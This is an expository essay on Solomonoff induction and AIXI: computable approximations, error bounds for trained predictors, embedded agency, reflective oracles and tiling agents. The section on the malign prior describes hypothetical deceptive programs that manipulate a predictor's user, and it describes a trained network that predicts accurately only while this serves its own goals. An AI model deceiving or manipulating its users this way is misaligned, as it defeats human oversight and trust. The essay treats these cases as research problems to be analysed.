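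Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) argues that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to the problem of computability, which is to use computable approximations, because these don't always converge with one another. Putnam's construction shows why. Given one computable approximation, we can build a sequence that defeats it, and a second approximation can give some weight to the program for that sequence. As the bits of the sequence come in, the second predictor becomes nearly certain of each next bit, while the first never does better than a coin toss.

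Someone can therefore have a predictor that is objective in the long run or one that a computer can approach, but the arguments for these two properties can't be combined. More computing time brings each approximation closer to its own ideal on fixed data, but if the amount of computing is fixed, more data may never bring the two approximations together. Neth's result doesn't establish how often this happens, and two sensible approximations may well agree about all the data that anyone cares about. But a defender would have to show this for the particular approximations, because the proof about the ideals doesn't cover them.

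The language matters more for AIXI, because an agent's choices affect what evidence it gets. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed languages in which AIXI behaves absurdly. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is a language whose shortest programs describe worlds where any departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. If doing nothing earns 0.1 per step out of a possible 1, and AIXI gives such worlds a credence of 95%, then any other action is worth at most 0.05 per step, so AIXI does nothing. It never learns that other actions don't lead to zero reward forever, because it would have to try one to find out.

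A predictor using the same language would recover, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicts. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of language. AIXI does meet a weaker standard, that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some, but they proved that every other policy meets it too.

One response is that nobody would choose such a language. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Cole Wyeth, another defender of the theory, accept that the choice may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. They suggest that the remedy may be to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it. This would help if the language were merely an unlucky choice. An agent that has read about thousands of people who acted without being punished will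 give little weight to worlds that punish all activity. It wouldn't help if the language were designed to favour worlds that punish only this agent, because records of other people's lives are not evidence against those worlds.

Ebtekar and colleagues make the dependence on a choice of language part of the theory instead of searching for a neutral language. They measure a program's length relative to an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can already access. The full text of *Hamlet* is well over 100,000 characters long, but a short program can retrieve it on a machine with access to a library. They prove that another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point only to the extent that it already contains extra information about the data. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that simplicity is arbitrary, but it concerns prediction, so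 it doesn't help an agent that never tries the forbidden action.

A more direct fix is to make the agent explore, for example by Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike and others proved in 2016 that such an agent approaches optimal behaviour on average. It will eventually do something other than nothing, but it will also try actions that really are disastrous.

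### Limiting the programs and the search

Hutter's attempt at a computable version is AIXItl, which limits programs to a length of l bits and a running time of t per step. It considers every program within these limits that chooses actions and estimates its own future reward. It keeps the programs for which it can find a proof that they never overestimate this reward, and at each step follows whichever gives the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits whose estimates have such a proof.

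The proof search takes an enormous amount of time, but it happens only once. After that, each step costs on the order of

t × 2^l

operations. A program of 100 bits is only as long as a dozen typed characters. If t is a million, a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. Each extra bit doubles the cost. AIXItl does improve with more resources, but as Genewein and colleagues note about such brute-force methods, computing power has to grow very rapidly to bring steady gains.

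*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness, Hutter and others, replaces programs with prediction suffix trees instead of limiting the programs' length. A tree with maximum depth D bases the probability of the next bit on at most the last D bits, and how many it uses depends on what those bits are. There are 458,330 such trees of depth 5 or less, and about 10¹⁸¹ of depth 10 or less. An algorithm called context tree weighting averages the predictions of all of them exactly, giving simpler trees more weight, but updates only about D entries for each new bit.

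They also replaced the complete search over future actions with Monte Carlo tree search, run inside the agent's learned model. The resulting program starts without the rules of any game, but it came close to the best possible score in several small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, a biased version of rock-paper-scissors and a poker game with a three-card deck.

In a simplified Pac-Man where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, it learned to find food and run away from ghosts, but had not yet learned to chase them after eating a power pill. A suffix tree also can't represent many patterns that have short programs. A tree of any practical depth can't distinguish the digits of π from random digits, and a tree of depth D can't capture a rule that depends on anything more than D bits ago. The Monte Carlo version keeps AIXI's structure, a weighted average of models followed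 by planning, but its guarantees no longer cover all computable environments.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed the planning. Their agent, AIQI, doesn't model its environment. Like Q-learning, it estimates the future reward from each action, but it does so by universal induction over possible return-predictors, which map the history and an action to a probability for each level of reward. The training data are AIQI's own past actions, labelled with the rewards that followed. AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, except on a small fraction of steps, when it acts at random.

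For any ε above 0, Kim and Lee can set AIQI's parameters so that in the long run the value of its behaviour comes within ε of the best achievable from its current position. Neither AIXI nor any other agent that never randomises has such a guarantee. However, an agent whose random exploration has led it into a bad situation still counts as optimal if nothing it could do would help.

AIQI still needs universal induction, so removing planning doesn't make it computable. The proof also requires the class of return-predictors to include the correct one for AIQI's own behaviour. That behaviour depends on the predictors, so the condition is partly circular. Kim and Lee show that a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, can satisfy this condition. Their theorem doesn't establish how long AIQI takes to learn. Its main contribution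 is to show that planning with a model isn't essential to this kind of optimality.

### Networks trained on random programs

Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), tried to train networks to behave like Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs in a simple universal language, ran them with limits on length and time, and trained networks to predict the outputs one symbol at a time. Larger networks generally did better. Training on these outputs also helped the networks predict other families of patterns, which suggests that they had learned more than the regularities specific to one generator.

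The method relies on a known result about training. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture of all the sources, each weighted by its probability of being drawn. If the sources are random programs, and the limits on their length and running time gradually rise, this predictor approaches Solomonoff's. A real network predicts less well than this ideal predictor, so its usefulness depends on how much a small shortfall matters.

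Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked this out. Let η be the network's excess log loss over a whole sequence, in bits, compared with the ideal mixture. On average over sources, weighted as in training, the extra squared error is at most 0.69η. In a particular environment μ whose shortest program has K bits, the total error can be as large as a constant times

K + η2^K

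They proved that errors of this order occur for some approximate predictors in infinitely many environments. If η is 0.001 and K is 10, the second term is about 1. If K is 30, it is about a million, although the average extra error is still below 0.0007.

The proof shows where such errors can occur. Suppose one training sequence in a million starts with a certain string. We alter the ideal predictor so that it guesses blindly for 1,000 symbols after that string and is otherwise unchanged. This adds at most 0.001 bits to its average loss, so a test of average performance would be unlikely to reveal the problem. But in an environment that always starts with that string, the predictor makes 1,000 blind guesses in a row.

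Developers can reduce the penalty for sources they care about by including more of them in the training data. If a family of such sources makes up a fraction λ of the data, the average approximation penalty over that family is proportional to η/λ, however rare the family was originally. This works only for families that someone has thought of.

Li and Teng's results also quantify Neth's dilemma. Suppose it takes c bits to translate between two languages, and we train a predictor with one language's prior and test it with the other's. For the exact predictor, the upper bound on average error rises by an amount proportional to c. For an approximate predictor, the bound also includes a term proportional to 4^c × η. With a 20-bit translator, 4^c is about a trillion. A real predictor's error might be far below the bound, but the claim that changing the language adds only a constant to the error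 holds in practice only when η is extremely small.

### When the agent chooses what to predict

A planning agent has less protection than a passive predictor, because its own choices determine which predictions matter. Suwandi extended Li and Teng's analysis to this case. The network learns from data that a training policy collected, and the agent then follows its own policy. Let κ be the largest ratio between how often the agent's policy reaches a situation and how often the training policy did. If the training policy took an action once in 100 opportunities and the agent always takes it, κ is at least 100.

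Suwandi's main theorem states that, in infinitely many computable environments, the excess prediction error can be of order

κη2^K

so the penalties for a rare environment and a rarely tried action can multiply. With η at 0.001, K at 10 and κ at 100, the expression rises from about 1 to about 100. A matching upper bound shows that it can't be of a larger order. For each such environment there is also a computable predictor that pays a penalty of this size, so the problem isn't simply a side effect of using uncomputable mathematics.

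The penalties multiply in full when the agent has received strong evidence that its environment is rare and then does something that training seldom covered. If the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes its environment from more common ones, the network's predictions should be as good as they are in the common ones, and only κ matters.

Suwandi also bounds how much reward the agent loses by planning with the network instead of the ideal mixture. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most

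√(2 ln 2 × κη)

when κ covers both the agent's policy and the best one. If η is 0.001, this gives 0.12 when κ is 10 and 0.37 when κ is 100. The bound is encouraging while κ stays small, but nothing in the planning keeps it small.

In one example, an agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices in a row. The network correctly predicts how good every sequence of choices is except one, which it predicts to be unusually good but is in fact unusually bad. Random training data include that sequence about once in a million attempts, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average loss. A planner that compares all the sequences will select that one and lose a quarter of the full range of reward. Maximising a proxy selects for errors in the same way, but here the error is in the model of the world rather than in the goal.

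Training on the agent's own behaviour doesn't solve the problem. In another of Suwandi's examples, a safe action is rewarded half the time and a riskier one nine times in ten, but the network predicts that the riskier one will be rewarded only one time in ten. If only the safe action is taken during training, the network's measured loss is perfect. The agent then keeps taking the safe action, so its experience never corrects the mistake. A gap in the training data can trap a learned model in this way, without the perverse language that Leike and Hutter needed to trap AIXI.

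These results apply to planning over a fixed number of steps, with probabilities that always add up to 1. AIXI's probabilities don't always add up to 1, because some programs stop producing output, so extending the theorem to AIXI would first require deciding what such a stop means for an agent. The results also compare the agent with an ideal planner that shares its uncertainty, not with one that knows the true environment.

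### Do language models count as approximations?

A language model is also a large network trained to minimise log loss on a huge variety of sequences. Genewein and colleagues say its initial training can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, which is closely related to Solomonoff induction. They say that adding search and planning to such a model would bring it closer to AIXI. Ebtekar and colleagues also see evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison and argues that self-improving AI would require programs that build symbolic models.

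The result about training gives the comparison some support, because a perfectly trained language model would be a Bayesian mixture of the sources of its text. But those sources are mostly people, weighted by how much they wrote, whereas Solomonoff's mixture contains all possible programs, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. The comparison therefore also requires the patterns in human writing to be so varied that a good predictor of them has to become a good predictor of almost anything computable. Results like those of Grau-Moya and colleagues make it plausible that a network can learn a general strategy from varied data, but their networks were trained on the output of random programs rather than on text.

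It should also be possible to state an approximation's error. For a language model this would be η, its excess loss relative to the ideal mixture, which nobody can measure because nobody can compute the ideal mixture's loss. Suwandi notes that work treating language models as approximations doesn't establish the required bound for any model in use. A low loss on ordinary text is not enough, since the model may still make large errors on rare sources. For now, Solomonoff induction is better described as a model of the goal of this kind of training than as something language models approximate to a known degree.

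Historically, the theory deserves even less credit. Genewein and colleagues, several of whom helped develop universal AI, write that it has not been the main force behind modern AI. Engineers developed large networks trained on text through experiment, and the explanation of these networks as compressors mostly came later. Shannon's exhaustive search at least supplied the definition of the best move that alpha-beta pruning preserves. AIXI has so far contributed only an explanation of language models, and the accuracy of that explanation remains hard to test.

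### The malign prior

Even if a perfect approximation were possible, it might not be desirable, because the universal prior might be malign, meaning that some of its programs contain agents who would manipulate its user. This worry goes back to an argument that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in 2016.

Suppose we use the Solomonoff prior to predict what a camera will record. A program that models our universe has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe to find the camera, which may take many bits. Now consider a program that specifies the laws of another universe, in which intelligent beings evolve. This program can be short because the beings arise from the laws, so it doesn't have to describe them. The beings may work out that someone elsewhere is making important decisions with the prior. They could then display a copy of our camera's data at a place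 in their universe that is easy to specify, so that a short program can read it out. When our decision matters to them, they would change what they display.

Christiano thought such programs might outweigh the honest one, because the beings can concentrate on data that people use for important decisions, while the honest program has to specify one camera among everything in its universe. If the honest program takes 1,000 bits and the deceptive ones have the combined weight of one 990-bit program, the deceptive ones start with 1,024 times as much weight. The honest and deceptive programs all fit the data until the crucial moment, so observation can't reduce the deceptive programs' advantage before then.

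This doesn't contradict Solomonoff's guarantee. A deceptive program loses its weight as soon as one of its predictions proves false, and the total squared error can't exceed about 693 when the honest program has 1,000 bits. But the theorem limits the number of errors, not the harm they do. A single wrong prediction could do serious harm if someone relied on it to decide whether a machine was safe to turn on.

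Several steps of the argument are speculative. The beings have to identify the language we use and the decisions we face, and want to influence us enough to spend resources on it. Nobody can calculate the weights of these hypotheses relative to others, which depend on the language. The argument shows that a prior over all programs includes such hypotheses, but not that they dominate.

Limits on computation are the main reason to think that the argument applies only to the ideal. Solomonoff's prior weights programs by length and ignores running time, so a program that simulates a universe for billions of years loses no weight for doing so. If we also divided each program's weight by its running time, a program that ran for 10⁵⁰ steps would lose as much weight as if it were 166 bits longer. A straightforward simulation of physics would lose weight in the same way, and most of the weight would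 shift to fast, rough models of what cameras tend to show. Practical predictors consist of such models, and a network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each symbol can't do enough to simulate a civilisation.

David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that the main worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff's prior, because any sufficiently capable reasoner might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will reward certain decisions. This would extend the problem to some systems that could be built, but only to those that reason about their own situation and act on what they conclude, so a program that just predicts the weather extremely well wouldn't be at risk.

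A different concern is that training might produce a network that has goals of its own and predicts accurately only as long as this serves them. The outcome would look similar, but the manipulator would be the trained network itself rather than an inhabitant of one of its hypotheses. Whether training produces such networks depends on the training process, and Christiano's argument about the lengths of programs provides no evidence either way.

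A guarantee about total or average error allows errors in the few places where they do the most damage. The imagined beings would exploit this weakness, and strong predictors in general share it. In Li and Teng's example, the predictor guesses blindly after a rare opening string, with no manipulator involved. For agents, Suwandi bounds the network's remaining loss after a given history by η/p, where p is the probability of that history in training. The guarantee is therefore 1,000 times weaker in a situation that arises once in 1,000 training runs.

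## Agents inside the world they reason about: an assumption about structure

AIXI is designed as if it were outside the world it predicts. It affects that world only through its actions, and the world affects it only through observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running their brain. A real machine is more like a character in the game. However much computing power it has, its computations are physical events, other agents can reason about it, and the world can alter or destroy it.

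### Why AIXI's hypotheses leave out worlds like its own

AIXI considers only environments that a program can generate, but no program can calculate AIXI's own choices. AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains an AIXI agent. The guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor do not apply to such a world, because they require the true process to have positive weight.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the same requirement in games. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the other players are using. In 1993 they proved that if all players in an endlessly repeated game know the rules, hold beliefs that contain a grain of truth and respond optimally to those beliefs, they will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

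Limiting AIXI's computation doesn't supply the missing grain of truth. Suppose a limited agent runs every environment program of up to 20 bits for at most a million steps per move. There are about two million such programs, so the agent itself needs about two trillion steps per move, and an identical rival is far too slow to be among its hypotheses. If its designers raise the limit to two trillion steps to include this rival, the agent's own moves will take about four quintillion steps, so a rival with the new design will also be too slow to be among its hypotheses.

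In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second if they differ. An AIXI agent will soon beat an opponent who always shows heads. If the opponent is another AIXI agent, neither agent's hypotheses include the other. Simulating each other doesn't help, because the first would have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this with the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned. The two agents might still play well, but the usual theorems don't guarantee it.

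Researchers could long supply a grain of truth only in small examples. One uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in a given round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that the example fails if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected against tit-for-tat may want to cooperate again so that the opponent will too, and none of the original strategies does that.

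*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy to the list is not enough. If Alice adds Bob's best strategy to her hypotheses, her own best strategy may change. Bob must then add her new strategy to his hypotheses, which may change his best strategy again. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

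### An agent that gives no weight to its own destruction

The boundary also leaves the agent's hardware out of its model of the world. AIXI plans as if it will always be there to receive the next observation and choose the best action. Suppose a robot controlled by an approximation of AIXI can earn a reward of 1 by dropping an anvil on the box that contains its computer. The robot expects a reward of 0.5 in each of the next 100 steps. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the anvil would destroy it, it would expect to lose 5 and would leave the box alone. If it gives no weight to its own destruction, it will drop the anvil.

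AIXI considers worlds in which rewards stop forever after a particular action. But none of its hypotheses describes the box as the place where its choices are calculated, and its past experience can't include having been crushed. More computing power would improve its predictions under each hypothesis but wouldn't add the missing hypothesis.

Cole Wyeth thinks critics have exaggerated this problem. In Hutter's design, environment programs receive the agent's actions as input, so they need no bits to explain where the actions come from. If a robot's arm always does what the agent chose, no physical explanation of the arm's movements can be simpler than copying them from that input. If tampering with the hardware sometimes makes the arm move differently, the agent can learn what causes this and avoid it, as long as the early damage is mild enough for the agent to survive and learn from.

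### Joint AIXI: predicting actions and observations together

An obvious way to remove the boundary is to make the agent's actions part of what it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter call this design joint AIXI. Each hypothesis is now a program that produces the whole history as a single sequence of alternating actions and observations. The agent uses its prior to predict what would follow each action it could take, and plans from those predictions. Researchers had usually assumed that this design would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it.

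The change makes the agent's own behaviour evidence about what kind of world it is in. Suppose two programs predicted the observations equally well, but one gave the agent's last action a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1. The first program's weight relative to the second then increases by a factor of nine.

Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't cover this agent, because the agent picks the best action instead of drawing one at random from its prior. No program can carry out that choice, so the real history comes from a source outside the agent's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter couldn't find a useful guarantee about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

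Wyeth and Hutter tested the design on perhaps the simplest possible environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. If the shortest program for copying the action has 10 bits, ordinary AIXI's prior loses at most about 10 bits in total while predicting the rewards, whatever the actions are. But they showed that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's prior never learns the pattern properly. The probability it gives to a correct copy keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. If that probability drops to 0.9 on 100 occasions, for instance, the probability of the whole series of correct copies is at most 0.00003, and in the long run it goes to 0. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane.

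The problem arises because some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Suppose the agent has just chosen 1, and the prior gives a probability of 0.6 to a reward of 1, 0.001 to a reward of 0, and 0.399 to there being no next symbol. Normalising the prior means dividing the probability of each symbol by their sum, which raises the probability of the correct prediction from 0.6 to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998.

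Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalised prior eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, even if an adversary chooses the actions, as long as the environment keeps producing observations. The theorem doesn't give a rate, so the agent might take a very long time to learn. They think the result probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, though nobody has settled the question.

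The failure might never happen in practice. The adversary's sequence has to be incomputable. Joint AIXI's own choices are also incomputable, so we can't rule out that joint AIXI would produce such a sequence by itself, but there is no particular reason to expect it to. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter describe a variant that weights each program only by how well it predicted the observations, not the actions. This variant always gives the observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's prior gives them, so it learns the copying environment without normalisation.

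### Reflective oracles

A more thorough repair puts the agent and its hypotheses on the same level. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an imaginary device, called an oracle, that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle itself. A question has the form "On input x, does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

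The oracle can exist because it is allowed to answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the oracle would be wrong, and it would also be wrong if it always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A fixed-point theorem, of the kind economists use to show that equilibria exist, guarantees that some oracle can answer every such question consistently.

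An agent with this oracle can choose its actions without simulating anyone. Suppose that its two available actions have expected values V₁ and V₂ between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

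Leike and colleagues used this construction to solve the grain-of-truth problem for the set of all environments that programs with access to the oracle can generate. This set includes every computable environment, a Bayesian mixture of the whole set, and any computable world containing other agents that act optimally according to such a mixture. These agents can therefore have one another among their hypotheses.

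They also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their procedure lists all the questions and, at stage k, looks for rounded answers to the first k that are consistent with what the programs do in k steps. If it can't extend its current answers consistently to the next stage, it changes them. Each answer eventually settles. Ten questions alone have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, so the proof shows that the oracle can be approximated but doesn't give a practical way to do it.

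Reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle, is therefore limit-computable, which ordinary AIXI is not. Ordinary AIXI had difficulty with tied or nearly tied actions, and the oracle can settle exact ties at random. In this case, a more realistic assumption about the agent's place in the world also made the design easier to compute.

If all the players know the rules of a repeated game, the theorem of Kalai and Lehrer now applies. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round will end up showing heads or tails at random, each about half the time. This is surprising for Bayesian players, because an agent that maximises its expected reward will randomise only if its actions are equally good. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, someone who has noticed that her opponent in rock-paper-scissors usually plays rock will play paper.

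In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact to prove that rational players will fail to learn to predict each other if every payoff changes by a small random amount. Two actions will then almost never be exactly equal in value, so the players won't randomise. This impossibility result doesn't apply to reflective agents, because their payoffs must have a finite description and the oracle can make values exactly equal. The convergence therefore depends partly on a precision that real payoffs may not have.

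When the players don't know the game, convergence can also fail. Leike and colleagues describe a match in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could win every round by doing the opposite of the first. But both players have priors like those that keep AIXI inactive. They expect disaster if they deviate from their routines, so neither ever does. If the players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response approaches 1.

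Reflective AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of programs, its planning and its separate channels for actions and observations, and adds a reflective oracle. It still needs unlimited computation, and all the players must use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and Wyeth and colleagues say it is hard to see how assuming a shared one could be justified. They speculate that the assumption might suit agents who share a culture, or the parts of a single mind. It is more reasonable when an agent uses the oracle only to reason about itself and its environment.

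### Agents that predict their own behaviour

AIXI assumes that it will act optimally from now on. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023, instead learns to predict its own actions. It has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each available action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as it expects to, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't search through plans for later actions.

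The example of Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book, shows the difference. Accepting and writing the review is worth 10, while declining is worth 5. An agent that assumes it will act optimally expects to write the review, so it accepts. An agent whose record suggests only a 10% chance that it would write the review values accepting at 1, so it declines. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI may also describe human planning, since we make plans without knowing what we will end up doing.

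Self-AIXI is meant to become as good as AIXI by repeatedly improving on its own predicted behaviour, much as AlphaZero's search and network improve each other. Catt and colleagues' argument for this assumes that the agent's true policy is among its hypotheses about itself. They gave no example where this holds, and Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using reflective oracles.

The argument also needs a technical condition on how the agent behaves after an action it would not normally take. Meulemans and colleagues report that the condition fails for mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior. Self-AIXI removes the need to plan far ahead, but it still relies on an incomputable mixture, and nobody has proved that, in general, it eventually performs as well as AIXI. Its prior also treats the agent and the environment as independent, so Self-AIXI doesn't expect its own choices to resemble other agents'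 choices.

### One program for the agent and everything else

Meulemans and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence in November 2025. In their framework, each hypothesis is a universe, a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. Joint AIXI is based on the same idea, but they use oracles to ensure that the agent's hypotheses include the universe it is in. The agent's predictions then converge to the truth without it having to treat its actions as an adversary's.

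The prior also leads agents to expect other agents to be like them. If one agent's program takes 1,000 bits, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, but two copies of the same agent take only a few more than 1,000 because the program can be reused. Since the prior favours short programs, it gives more weight to universes whose agents are similar. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

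An agent's choice can change when it treats that choice as evidence about what another agent will do. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q, whichever choice that is, then cooperating is worth 3q on average and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, so identical copies should cooperate.

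Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning because it recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects count. A defender would reply that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential view is the rational one for an agent that knows it is part of the world, but philosophers still disagree about this.

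They proved that their agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs may be wrong about choices the agent never makes. For example, an agent that always cooperates gets no evidence about what its copy would have done if the agent had defected. Under additional conditions, the agents reach a stronger equilibrium that depends on how similar they really are.

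The framework can use ordinary reflective oracles, but Meulemans and colleagues also constructed another kind, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions of the form "After the history x, does the universal mixture give the next bit b a probability greater than p?" The mixture covers programs that can consult the inductor, so it predicts agents that use its predictions.

A reflective oracle can arbitrarily distribute the probability of a program that never produces an answer. The inductor leaves this probability out of the mixture, as Solomonoff's predictor does. But every agent must use the same prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions per action. The agents can therefore plan optimally only for a fixed number of steps, though that number can grow over time. Meulemans and colleagues consider AI agents built on language models a practical counterpart, since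 they also predict actions and observations in a single sequence. But their design still requires unlimited computation, like the other repaired designs.

### Approving a successor

An agent inside the world can also build other agents, including improved versions of itself. The agent can use exact simulation to decide whether to build a successor, but only if the successor is smaller than itself. Yudkowsky gives exact simulation as an example of a simplification that removes the interesting question. The agent needs another way to trust a successor that is larger or cleverer.

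In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that use proofs instead. Such an agent has a formal system T, for instance the standard axioms of arithmetic, and takes an action only if T proves it safe. Suppose the agent could build a successor that follows the same rule on faster hardware. The agent can't predict what the successor will do, but a proof that all the successor's actions will be safe may be enough. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called agents that approve successors like themselves tiling agents, since the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

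The proof looks easy. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe, so b will be safe. But the last step assumes that whatever T proves is true. For every action b, the agent therefore has to prove in T that

if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove a sentence of this form only if it also proves "b is safe" outright. An agent that could prove the sentence for every action could therefore prove that every action was safe, including dropping an anvil on its own computer.

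To see why, let C be the claim that dropping the anvil is safe, and suppose that T proves "if T proves C, then C". We can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then C". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If T proves L, then T also proves that it has proved L. Putting these together, T proves C. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves C".
2. By our supposition, T also proves "if T proves C, then C". It therefore proves "if T proves L, then C".
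3. This is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
4. T can verify that it has proved L, and so it proves C.

This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. A faster computer doesn't remove it, because the argument already allows T unlimited time to search for proofs. Limiting the search doesn't remove it either, because Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

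One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. But after 100 generations the agent uses T and cannot approve another successor this way, and a self-improving agent should not have to reason with weaker assumptions after every improvement.

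Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a technical method that lets every generation use the same system, by replacing the counter with an unspecified number. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They mainly studied deterministic worlds, and they called their extension to probabilities and expected utility very crude.

In 2025 James Payor sketched a different approach, a small tiling result in which an agent proves that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. This is easier because a successor that acts only when it finds a proof will, by design, have a proof for everything it does. The agent doesn't need to prove that provable claims are true. Whoever runs the agent must still trust the proof system T, as anyone who relies on a proof must trust the system behind it.

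Abram Demski and collaborators have been studying when an agent that reasons with probabilities should expect its successor to choose at least as well as it would. To answer this, the agent must assign probabilities to the results of calculations it hasn't carried out, a problem known as logical uncertainty. There is still no generally accepted account of how a realistic agent should decide to trust a more capable successor.

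### Repairing AIXI or starting again

Soares concluded that AIXI is a poor model for studying how to build a safe and powerful AI. His main reason was that AIXI can't modify itself, because its design assumes it will always be AIXI. A system that improves itself must be able to acquire new computers and change its own design while keeping its goals, and the theory of AIXI can't describe this.

He also imagined an agent negotiating with someone who can read its code. The agent might need to run a particular calculation just to show that it will keep its side of a bargain. AIXI has no reason to do so, because in all its hypotheses the environment responds only to its actions, not to the computation that produces them.

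Wyeth agrees that the original AIXI doesn't address self-improvement, but he expects that some "embarrassingly small modification" will overcome the problems of embeddedness or at least patch them. He notes that people believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from the physical world, yet they survived and eventually discovered neuroscience. Evolution had partly patched the problem, for example with pain. Language model training doesn't address embeddedness either, though many people expect these models to become generally intelligent.

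He thinks Soares's negotiation is unrealistic, and that people would do badly at it too if someone were scanning their brains. If such cases did matter, a designer could let the agent choose some of its own thoughts as it chooses actions. He also thinks giving an AI human values in the first place is harder than getting it to pass them on to its successors, so he doesn't regard tiling as the main obstacle to alignment.

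The evidence so far supports Wyeth's view about other agents. Adding a reflective oracle gave AIXI-like agents a grain of truth about each other while keeping most of the original design. The evidence about physical embeddedness is much weaker. Reflective oracles let an agent reason about equally powerful agents, but they don't protect it from a falling anvil or help it judge a new design for itself. Wyeth's comparison with human evolution is also limited, because natural selection produced pain after a great many animals that lacked it had died, and the designers of a powerful AI may not be able to risk many failures.

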